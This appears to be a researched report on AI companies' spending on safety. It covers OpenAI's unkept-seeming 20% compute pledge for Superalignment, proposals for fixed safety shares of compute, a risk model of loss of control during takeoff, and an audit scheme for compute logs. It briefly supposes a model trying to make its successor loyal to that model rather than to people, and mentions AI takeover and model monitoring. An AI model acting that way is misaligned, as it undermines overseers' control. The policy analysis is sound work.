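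Google DeepMind's main team for the safety of advanced AI wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in the previous year and by another 37% so far that year. Together, that is nearly a doubling, but the team did not give a headcount, so it could have grown from 20 people to 38 or from 100 to 190. Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. These frameworks cover procedures, and neither company is known to have published figures for the staff, money or compute behind them.

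AI companies also don't disclose figures much more basic than safety spending. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked about being "extremely transparent" and that Dario Amodei has written that the public deserves to know what is going on. Ritchie asks the companies to start by releasing the amount of compute they used to train each model, which they know and could release immediately. This would give outsiders part of the total against which to compare safety work, but wouldn't show how much compute goes to safety.

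### Estimates from outside

Former employees are one source of information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that spring, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can), and that departures had reduced the number to about 16. The estimate is old and depends on his memory and his definition of a safety researcher. OpenAI would presumably have included staff who dealt with misuse of its existing products, which would have made the number much larger. The decline is better evidence than either count because he applied the same definition to both. Even so, insiders can only report the changes they know about, and their knowledge becomes outdated after they leave.

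Another approach is to look at what the companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* gathered 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had one of Google's Gemini models estimate from each title the probability that the piece was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety work changed over time.

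The method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it measures only what companies publish. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best training methods secret and few reasons to withhold safety papers, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their publications than of their work. The method also counts a three-page note the same as a year's work by twenty people. The sources differ too, since OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to put on the front page of their research blogs, while Google DeepMind keeps an index of papers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* therefore advises readers to discount the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two, and suggests that Google DeepMind's share is the closest to how researchers actually divide their time.

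Outsiders have better estimates of total compute. Epoch AI used OpenAI's own power figures to estimate how many chips the company could run, given the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. For the end of 2025, it got 1.74 million H100 equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work), with a 90% chance that the true number is between 1.25 and 2.19 million. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of spending on cloud computing in 2025 and the prices of rented chips, gave a similar figure of 1.64 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI had about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

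The estimate for Anthropic, a little over a million H100 equivalents, is less reliable. It starts from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on a rival's size. That figure would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several explanations, including that Anthropic's chips may be cheaper and that much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI does not fully settle which chips to count, because their parent companies also use chips for things like recommending advertisements.

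Outsiders can estimate an AI company's total computing power because a large cluster of chips leaves traces that are hard to hide. It draws power, and other companies sell the chips and rent them out. Nvidia's annual report mentioned an unnamed "AI research and deployment company", which Epoch AI takes to be OpenAI, that accounted for a meaningful part of its revenue. Safety work leaves no separate trace. Chips used to test a safeguard sit in the same buildings, use the same electricity and come from the same suppliers as chips used to train the next model. Better satellite pictures or leaked invoices would therefore improve estimates of the total but not of the safety share.

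### Ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, is one of two organisations that publicly grade AI companies. It asks a panel of experts to mark them for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The panel considers factors such as risk assessment, governance and published safety research, so a good grade can reflect good documents as much as a large budget. Two companies with the same grade could easily have very different numbers of people working on safety.

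The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose, with one point for each of 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, though the companies and indicators also changed. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, and companies were especially secretive about training data and training compute. One indicator covers how a developer divides compute among the teams that build and release a model, which is close to disclosing the share that goes to safety.

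A company can earn a point on such an index without disclosing any amounts. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point for explaining how it acquires data. The passage it relies on lists public web pages, third-party data, paid contractors, users who opted in and material that Anthropic generated itself, but not how much came from each. That is a reasonable standard for a question about methods. An indicator for safety spending would have to be stricter, because every frontier developer can truthfully list several kinds of safety work.

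The table gives the figures for safety specifically; a dash means that no public figure is known.

| Company | Safety staff | Safety money | Safety compute | Source | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | – | About 6% of research and development compute, one week in July 2026 | The company, as reported by IT之家 | None at publication; planned |
| OpenAI | About 16 on general-AI safety, August 2024 | – | – | A former employee, in *Fortune* | None known |
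| Google DeepMind | Growth only: 39% in 2023, 37% in part of 2024 | – | – | The safety team | None known |
| Meta | – | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | – | – | – | – | – |

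## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which would work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

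The words "to date" limit the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, however much it bought afterwards. This limit was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post left the two words out and wrote of 20 per cent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include chips OpenAI had yet to buy. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which was true in July 2023.

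OpenAI was also vague about who would get the compute. It called the new team its main bet in basic research, but said it expected "many teams to contribute". It was clearer about the purpose, saying that work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation, would continue alongside the new team's work.

### Ten months later

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leike then wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is the best evidence that something had gone wrong, because Leike ran the team and spoke on the record, though he gave no figure for how much compute it received.

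A few days later, in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported accounts from about six people familiar with the team. They said that OpenAI allocated its compute every quarter, and that the team's share never came close to 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

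One source said the team found it hard to argue back because nobody had ever told its members how to calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. The sixth source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the promise depended on Sutskever's influence in the company, which nobody outside could have known when it was made.

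Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares. People who left OpenAI had to sign agreements that let the company take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never used this power and was changing the paperwork. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot judge how close each one was to the budget.

### OpenAI's answer

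Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024, asking first whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was. Unfortunately, this wording allowed OpenAI to answer yes without giving a number.

OpenAI answered yes, telling the senators that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured" over "a multi-year period", and that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. It did not say what percentage it had used so far. Altman repeated the point on social media on 1 August, in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, describing a commitment of "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety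 efforts across the entire company".

The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI. OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and said that several teams would work on that problem. Press accounts that describe the 20% as the Superalignment team's own allocation go beyond this wording. If other teams were using large amounts of compute on the problem, the Superalignment team's complaints would not prove that OpenAI had broken its promise.

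But OpenAI's answer described the compute's purpose much more loosely than its promise had. "Safety efforts" can include filtering ChatGPT conversations, which the company had listed in 2023 as separate work. The four-year period had also become "multi-year". Altman's post left out the reference to compute already secured, so anyone who read it alone would think OpenAI had promised a fifth of everything it now ran, a far bigger commitment than the one in the letter.

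### One or two per cent

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, because the commitment had never been realistic. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*, in his newsletter, thezvi.

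The article reports the researchers' belief that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, then immediately notes that OpenAI disputes "this". The denial may not cover the 1–2% figure. Farrow and Marantz's four sources may overlap with Kahn's six, so the two articles may be less independent than they look. Still, they agree with each other and with what Leike wrote under his own name. It is reasonable to believe that the team got far less than 20%. The exact share, the age of the chips and the conversation with Murati are less certain.

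Leike also told *The New Yorker*, on the record, that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". So announcing safety spending can help a company with its own researchers as well as with investors. These researchers were far better placed than any investor to notice that the chips had not arrived, but even they could not say exactly how many they had been promised.

The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have revealed the real figures. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders for abandoning its charitable mission, and the case reached a jury in spring 2026. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified on 11 May that the Superalignment team had been doing "the most important work for the long term". The article adds that the team ended shortly after he left. But The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that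 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another safety team, said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her team and Superalignment. The earlier date for Superalignment's end is more likely right, since Kahn reported it within days.

Altman testified on 12 May and, according to Local News Matters (2026), was cross-examined at length about whether he tells the truth. None of these three court reports mentions the 20%. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its promise about compute.

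### How much is 20%?

OpenAI's growth since 2023 has made the choice between readings enormous. The company's capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. The 0.2 gigawatts that Epoch AI gives for 2023 is a year-end figure, so the stock that July was probably smaller. For the pledge's last year there is only a forecast. OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year, according to Quartz (2026). The table below takes that as 10 gigawatts and compares three readings of the promise:

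- **Moving share:** OpenAI gives safety a fifth of whatever compute it has at the time.
- **Fixed stock:** OpenAI sets aside a fifth of its 2023 chips and runs them for safety throughout the four years.
- **Spread stock:** OpenAI gives safety a fifth of what its 2023 chips can do in one year, in four equal parts. This is the "5% a year" that Kahn's source mentioned.

| | Total capacity | Moving share | Fixed stock | Spread stock |
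|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 0.2 GW | 0.04 GW (20%) | 0.04 GW (20%) | 0.01 GW (5%) |
| End of 2024 | 0.6 GW | 0.12 GW (20%) | 0.04 GW (6.7%) | 0.01 GW (1.7%) |
| End of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 0.38 GW (20%) | 0.04 GW (2.1%) | 0.01 GW (0.5%) |
| 2027, if OpenAI's forecast holds | 10 GW | 2 GW (20%) | 0.04 GW (0.4%) | 0.01 GW (0.1%) |

By the last year, the most generous reading requires 200 times as much compute as the least generous. OpenAI had a reason to give investors a high forecast, but even if it reaches only 5 gigawatts, the fixed stock would still be less than 1% of the total. Measuring compute by power also understates the change, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. A safety team left on 2023 chips would have a smaller share of the calculations than of the electricity.

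OpenAI's computing capacity was probably around 0.3 gigawatts when it disbanded the team in May 2024, assuming capacity grew steadily that year. The spread stock would then have been about 3% of that capacity, and the fixed stock about 13%. The team reportedly got 1–2%, which is less than either. That is consistent with the pledge only if OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute near the end of the pledge period, which the announcement doesn't rule out.

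Such a schedule would also take very little of OpenAI's compute. If OpenAI used 1.5% of a year's work by the 2023 chips in each of the first three years, it would owe the remaining 15.5% in the fourth. That is 0.031 gigawatts, or about 0.3% of the compute of a company running 10 gigawatts. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still literally keep the promise. But doing so this way would hardly serve the promise's purpose, because OpenAI's stated goal was to solve the main technical problems within those same four years, and researchers can't do much with compute that arrives at the end.

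The base is also uncertain, because OpenAI has never published how much compute it had secured by July 2023, and a company can secure compute long before it has any chips to run. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that by April 2026 OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts, about five times what it had in operation at the end of 2025. If "secured" in July 2023 included contracts of this kind, every figure for the fixed and spread stock should be higher.

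The promise is even easier to keep if its purpose is widened from superintelligence to safety in general. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's system for monitoring its own models adds roughly 20% to the compute those models use when they run. The match with the pledge's 20% is a coincidence, and OpenAI does not present the monitoring as fulfilling the pledge. But monitoring is surely a "safety effort". Monitoring models that run on 0.05 gigawatts, less than 3% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, would use the whole spread stock of 0.01 gigawatts. On the loosest reading of the 2023 promise, OpenAI could therefore meet it through routine supervision of its own models, without running any experiments on aligning superintelligence.

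### What the promise left out

For a pledge of this kind to be checkable, it needs at least seven terms. OpenAI's had parts of four.

| Term | OpenAI's pledge in 2023 | What would make it checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date", with no amount | A stated number of chip-hours, or a share of a total that the pledge defines |
| Period | Four years, with no schedule | A minimum for every quarter |
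| Recipient | A new team, with "many teams" contributing | Named teams, each with its own allocation |
| Qualifying work | Alignment of superintelligence, without a definition | Written rules for work that has more than one purpose |
| Reporting date | None | Fixed dates, with a figure for the whole period since the last report |
| Checker | None | An outsider who can inspect the records of computing jobs |
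| Penalty | None | A cost the company cannot waive |

Specifying the base and the period would have done the most good for the least effort. If the pledge had set a minimum number of chip-hours for each quarter, Leike could have shown McGrew or the board exactly how far behind the company was, and nobody could have told him that the shortfall would be made up later. The pledge would also have had to specify the type of chip, or count calculations instead of hours, to stop the company from meeting the minimum with its oldest machines.

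A named recipient also matters because somebody has to notice that the compute is missing and be entitled to complain. OpenAI told the senators that the promise had been to the whole company, which meant that no particular team could say it hadn't received its promised compute.

If the pledge had included reporting dates, outsiders would not have had to wait for resignations to learn whether OpenAI was keeping it. The public learned of the refused requests ten months after the announcement, from people who were afraid to give their names, and learned of the 1–2% figure almost two years after that. A quarterly figure could have revealed the problem by the end of 2023, while the team still existed, but only if someone outside OpenAI could have checked it.

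The pledge set no penalty, and OpenAI is not known to have paid one. Even if the law on misleading statements could provide a penalty, OpenAI would have had a good defence, because a court would first have to decide what the company owed and by when. On the reading most favourable to OpenAI, nothing is overdue until July 2027.

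## Would a pledge of a fixed share of compute make AI safer?

A company whose pledge had all the terms that OpenAI's lacked would still have to choose what share of its compute to pledge. People have proposed several shares, for quite different reasons.

### Where the numbers come from

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as the economist Li Gan recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). International groups of scientists made similar calls around the same time. The one-third figure reflects a priority more than an estimate of need. Because it applies to spending, a company could meet it largely through salaries and give safety far less than a third of its chips.

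A newer proposal ties the share to model capability. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies give safety 25% of compute by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability, and more after that. The 25% is the midpoint of a range taken from nuclear power, where plants often spend at least 20–30% of their capital costs on safety.

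The score of 205 appears to come from comparing Chernobyl, which did about $700 billion of damage, with what ptd considers the worst AI attack so far. That attack, the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, cost $3–6 billion at a time when the strongest public model scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, as ptd assumes, going from 169 to 205 means 7.2 doublings. That multiplies the damage by nearly 150, to roughly $440–880 billion, a range that includes the Chernobyl figure.

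ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison has a further problem: the 20–30% is what safety ends up costing once engineers and regulators have decided what a plant needs. Nobody told the builders to spend a quarter of the budget and then asked them what to buy. The better argument in the post is political. Companies might actually accept 25%, and it would set a precedent, even though ptd says it "seems like a bad joke" beside plans that hold research to less than 20% of compute.

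One of those plans is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop and also published the proposals by Dean, Larsen and Lifland. The paper suggests that US law require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for openly published safety research, with both numbers offered as examples. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, so the safety minimum is partly a way to use chips that the law would keep out of capabilities research.

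The AI Futures Project would start the safety minimum near 5% of compute, low enough that little would be lost if all of it effectively went to capabilities, and raise it once the publication rules work. Because companies would have to publish the research they did with this compute, auditors would not need to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. A company that used the compute for capabilities research would pay for all the chips and then share the results with its competitors. But companies would keep their best code and methods out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the research less relevant to their real models. Auditors could therefore approve exceptions, for example for code that reveals how a model is built.

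In the one week Anthropic has reported, safety research probably used 3% to 6% of the company's total compute. A 25% minimum would be four to eight times that.

### A model of who should pay

None of these numbers comes from a calculation of how much risk the compute would remove. Gan attempts such a calculation for a single AI company during a "takeoff", the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. In this calculation, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. The company's compute doubles every six months, with 50% going to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

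Capability runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and it rises at this speed:

speed = φ × √(x × K)

Here K is the company's total compute, x is the share that goes to capabilities research, and φ, which rises tenfold by the end, is how productive research is with the models available at the time. Because of the square root, halving x cuts the speed by about 30%, and the takeoff lasts 22.1 months.

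Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

knowledge gained per month = σ × (½ + ½√(s / 5%))

In this equation, s is the share of compute spent on safety and σ is a constant. The first ½ represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company learns from studying models it has already deployed. The rest grows with s, but with diminishing returns, so doubling s from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

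The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its chance per month is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger per month at a given level of capability, and k is the danger of each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves all later danger. H is the total danger over the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

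A regulator chooses the shares that minimize H, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the service they would otherwise have received during the takeoff, which is about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company.

Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capabilities research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before dangerous capabilities arrive but also keeps the company at each risky level for longer. In Gan's main case, the benefit of the added safety knowledge outweighs the harm of the longer exposure, and compute taken from capabilities research removes 25% more hazard than the same amount taken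 from customers.

Slowing research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will release when the takeoff ends. If all those chips can then serve customers, taking compute from customers now removes 0.084 of hazard per unit of lost service, more than the 0.062 removed by taking it from research. If none of them can, taking compute from research removes 0.111 and is the better option. The two options are equal when customers end up with 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff.

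That threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If capabilities research takes more than 64% of compute, slowing it is cheaper however many chips customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, paying customers received at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan infers from this that extra safety compute should come from capabilities work, but concedes that the research share could be lower. If free users accounted for ten of those 73 points, the research share would fall below 64%.

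### How a fixed share performs

In Gan's headline results, extra safety compute cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a more hopeful starting estimate. These reductions come from a schedule that begins with more than a third of compute in safety and lowers the share in steps. A fixed share does not achieve them. The table compares schedules that take all the extra compute from customers and reduce their service by the same amount.

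| Safety's share of compute | Catastrophe, starting from 75% | Catastrophe, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout (no extra safety) | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | About 16% |
| 25.8% until capability is 30% of the way to the end, then 5% | 52.1% | About 14% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by halfway | 51.0% | 13.8% |

The two figures marked "about" assume that hazard falls by the same proportion as in the 75% case. A fixed share achieves most of the reduction, and one planned change to the share achieves most of the rest.

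Gan's best schedules start high and fall, whereas ptd and the AI Futures Project want safety's share to rise over time. In Gan's model, starting high helps because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose little from early safety compute while the company's models and total compute are still modest. But Gan also assumes in the main case that lessons from weak models stay fully useful for strong ones, and that the danger ends with the takeoff.

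The AI Futures Project argues that time late in the takeoff is more valuable for safety research because smarter AI can help with it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly argues that slowing down to study the alignment of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In Gan's equations, safety compute should grow relative to customer compute only if a month of safety work becomes more than three times as productive over the takeoff. If Amodei is even roughly right about the last three years, that condition is plausible.

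A pledge also commits a company before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Gan tests this with 13 versions of the technology, looking for the constant shares that do least badly in the worst case. In the ten versions where safety work does not also make models more capable, these shares bring the probability of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of what a regulator with full knowledge could have achieved. In the other three, the gap is up to 5.9 points at the main budget. Customers lose less than expected in those versions, and a regulator who had known this would have put more into safety.

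This mildly supports pledges, since it suggests that a company can pledge a share before it knows how productive safety research is. But the finding compares constant shares only with other constant shares, and a constant share still does 6.7 points worse than the best schedule in the table.

Gan also assumes that safety research works. The AI Futures Project gave the 75% figure "for the sake of example" and guessed that a strict safety regime could reduce it to around 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets σ to match. The results therefore depend on safety research being that productive and are not evidence that it is. They depend just as heavily on the assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff. In one test where the danger continues, the probability of catastrophe is above 99% with the fixed share.

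### What a fixed share has going for it

In Gan's model, the company has no motives of its own, and the regulator sees and enforces every share. Real companies have managers who might take chips from a safety test at the end of a quarter, and the best reasons for a fixed share concern those managers.

A single percentage is easy to remember and to cite in an argument. When a manager wants the safety team's chips for a product launch, the head of the team or a board member can point to the number. To take the chips anyway, the manager has to miss the target, relabel other work as safety or change the pledge in public. Regular outside checks, discussed in the next section, would make the first two hard to hide.

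A fixed share also grows with a company's total compute. A company that doubles its compute every six months and pledges 10% of it to safety has to quadruple its safety compute within a year, without anyone having to argue for the increase each quarter. OpenAI's pledge counted only the compute the company had secured by July 2023, so it required no such growth.

Outsiders can compare companies of different sizes by the share of compute each pledges, provided the companies define total compute in the same way. The AI Futures Project argues that a government could not easily use a compute rule to punish a company it disliked, because the rule applies equally to every frontier company. Risk assessments are easier to misuse because they depend on an assessor's judgement, and nobody can prove that a judgement was biased. A common rule also matters to the companies, since one that gave up a quarter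 of its compute alone would fall behind its rivals, but they would roughly keep their relative positions if they all did so.

The same simplicity means that a fixed share doesn't adjust to the level of risk. Lifland calls such limits unconditional and contrasts them with limits that depend on a risk assessment or a capability score. The AI Futures Project admits that holding AI research to a constant percentage of compute gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, although the time would be more useful later, when they are stronger.

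### Is compute what safety research lacks?

A compute pledge doesn't supply good research questions or people who can tell a good experiment from a bad one. If safety research is short of either, a company could meet a 25% pledge by running its existing experiments on larger models and learn little more.

The evidence is mixed on whether pledging a fixed share of compute would make AI safer. OpenAI's Superalignment team complained that it could not get enough compute, so at least one team seems to have had more experiments than it could run. The AI Futures Project notes that some lines of safety research need a great deal of compute, as does closer monitoring of models in use. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, though he runs a company that builds them. Compute can also make up for part of the shortage of researchers, now that companies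 use AI agents to do research.

None of this shows that a company could immediately make good use of four to eight times its present share. Starting at 5% would help, as would the AI Futures Project's suggestion to let companies meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety non-profits, which would bring in other people's ideas.

Gan's equations can be used to quantify the objection that ideas, rather than compute, are the bottleneck in safety research. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8% nearly triples it but speeds up safety learning by only 36%, because half of all learning is assumed to need no dedicated compute. If that half were nine-tenths, learning would speed up by just 7%. Gan finds that in this case any extra safety compute should come from capabilities research, because slower progress gives all safety learning more time, including the part that needs no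 dedicated compute. People who think ideas are the bottleneck therefore have equally good reasons to doubt a compute pledge and to want slower progress.

### Floors, ceilings and quality

A pledged minimum can also become a maximum. A company that would have devoted 12% of its compute to safety might pledge 10%, then face pressure to cut the other two percentage points because they earn it no credit under the pledge. This concern is based on reasoning rather than evidence from AI companies. It matters most when the minimum is low, and a 5% minimum is about what Anthropic may already devote to safety.

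A flat floor also discourages early effort. A company that gives safety 30% of its compute this year must still give the full share next year, so it gains nothing by doing safety work early, as Gan's best schedules require. The pledge could instead set an average over several years, with a lower minimum for each quarter so that the company cannot leave all its safety work to the end. Publishing the actual share, not just whether the company met the pledge, would give it some reason to exceed the minimum.

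The share of compute also doesn't measure the quality of the work. As a partial remedy, Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure, perhaps every two weeks, describe about 30 projects drawn at random from the work a company does not count as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of that compute went to worthless projects, the chance that at least one would appear among the 30 is about 96%. Readers could spot padding this way, but they would find it much harder to judge whether the sensible-looking projects were the right ones. That depends on how far the work lowers the risk, which logs of computing jobs don't record.

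Some of the most valuable safety decisions barely change how much compute a company uses for safety. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to that model rather than to people. The company should withdraw the model until it has good safeguards, but doing so might not change the share of compute it devotes to safety. Partly for this reason, the group would eventually prefer a legal limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, although it expects companies to pressure whoever assesses the risk.

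Another complaint is that a company can increase its safety compute while giving safety a lower priority. If its safety compute doubles in a year, it can announce that it has doubled its effort, even if its total compute quadrupled and safety's share therefore halved. A pledge of a fixed share prevents this, unlike a pledge in chip-hours or dollars.

But a fixed share of all compute can also hide a fall in safety's priority. Suppose a company starts with Gan's split of 50% for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, then moves 20 points from customers to capabilities research. Safety still gets 5%, so the company has kept its pledge, but it now uses 14 units of compute on capabilities research for every unit on safety research, up from 10.

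Closing this gap requires a limit on capabilities research. The AI Futures Project sets one indirectly by allotting 70% of compute to customers and 25% to safety, which leaves only 5% for capabilities research. By Gan's equation for research speed, cutting that share from 50% to 5% would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to about 33, and this delay of about 15 months exceeds the 12-month limit. The group assumes that safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, in which case the takeoff would last about 28 months.

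A company that pledged 25% of its compute to safety would not slow capabilities research if it took all of that compute from serving customers. Dean and Larsen propose capping capabilities compute directly, at 15%, instead of setting a minimum for safety. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by about a year. They think that would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, so they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

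## How could an outsider check a claimed share of compute?

A safety minimum and a cap on capabilities research mean little unless outsiders can check whether the company is keeping to them. According to Lifland, auditors have to confirm both that the company uses the compute they can see as it claims and that it isn't using other compute they can't see.

### Counting chips

Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute from chip sales, cloud bills and power use, and an auditor can check the company's claims against the same records. Staff time and internal budgets leave no such outside records, so they are harder to check.

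*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, adds that inspectors can measure compute in several ways, including operations per second and memory, and that only a few companies have a great deal of it. The advisers think inspectors can verify both the amount of compute and its allocation now or in the near future, though that claim is much safer for the amount than for the allocation.

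An auditor can check the amount by comparing outside records with the company's own. Suppose cloud bills show that a company rented a million chips for two weeks, which is 336 million chip-hours. The company's logs record 300 million chip-hours of work, and it estimates that chips stood idle for another 24 million. That leaves 12 million unexplained, or 3.6% of the total. If the company says that safety research got 6%, or about 20 million chip-hours, the gap is more than half the compute claimed for safety, so the auditor has good reason to ask about it.

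But bills and meters can't show what the chips were doing, so an auditor checking how a company divides its compute needs records that only the company can make.

### The Dean and Larsen audit

In their November 2026 proposal, Dean and Larsen set out what those records should contain. They designed the audit to verify a slowdown in capabilities research, but much of it would also work for checking a safety share. They published the proposal quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they are "not very confident in any given detail".

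The company starts by logging every computing job in one database. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time, plus details that depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who ran it | What else the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; links to the agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents it started |
| Serving customers | The customer's account | Model; amount of text; whether the text feeds into training; the transcript, unless the customer's terms forbid keeping it |
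| The company's own use of its models | The staff account | The same, plus links to any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model; amount of text; a link to the work it monitors; the transcript, with the same exception |

The links matter because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. If a researcher asks an agent to build a test for deception and the agent launches forty small training runs, an auditor who sees only the runs may not know what they are for. The links let the auditor trace all forty back to the original request.

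Next, the company converts its different chips to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. Without this step, a company could overstate safety's share by giving safety its oldest machines, as OpenAI reportedly did with the Superalignment team. Suppose safety gets 10 of every 100 chip-hours, all on old chips, and everything else runs on chips that do 2.5 times as much work per hour. Safety then has 10% of the chip-hours but only 10 / (10 + 225), or 4.3%, of the computing. No single conversion ratio is right for every job, because a new chip may be twice as fast at one task and four times as fast at another. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the ratios they use.

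The company then classifies each job as capabilities work or not, using both AI and people. Dean and Larsen say the exact definition isn't very important as long as a company can't get large capability gains from work it classes as something else. That is reasonable for a cap on capabilities research, but to confirm a safety share, an auditor would have to sort the research not classed as capabilities work again and exclude whatever does nothing for safety.

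Idle compute needs its own estimate. This includes spare machines kept ready in case others fail, machines out of service, and new racks not yet running. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, idle compute exceeds all non-capabilities research combined, so a poor estimate could leave a lot of compute misclassified. An auditor could check the estimate against electricity records, since busy chips draw far more power than idle ones.

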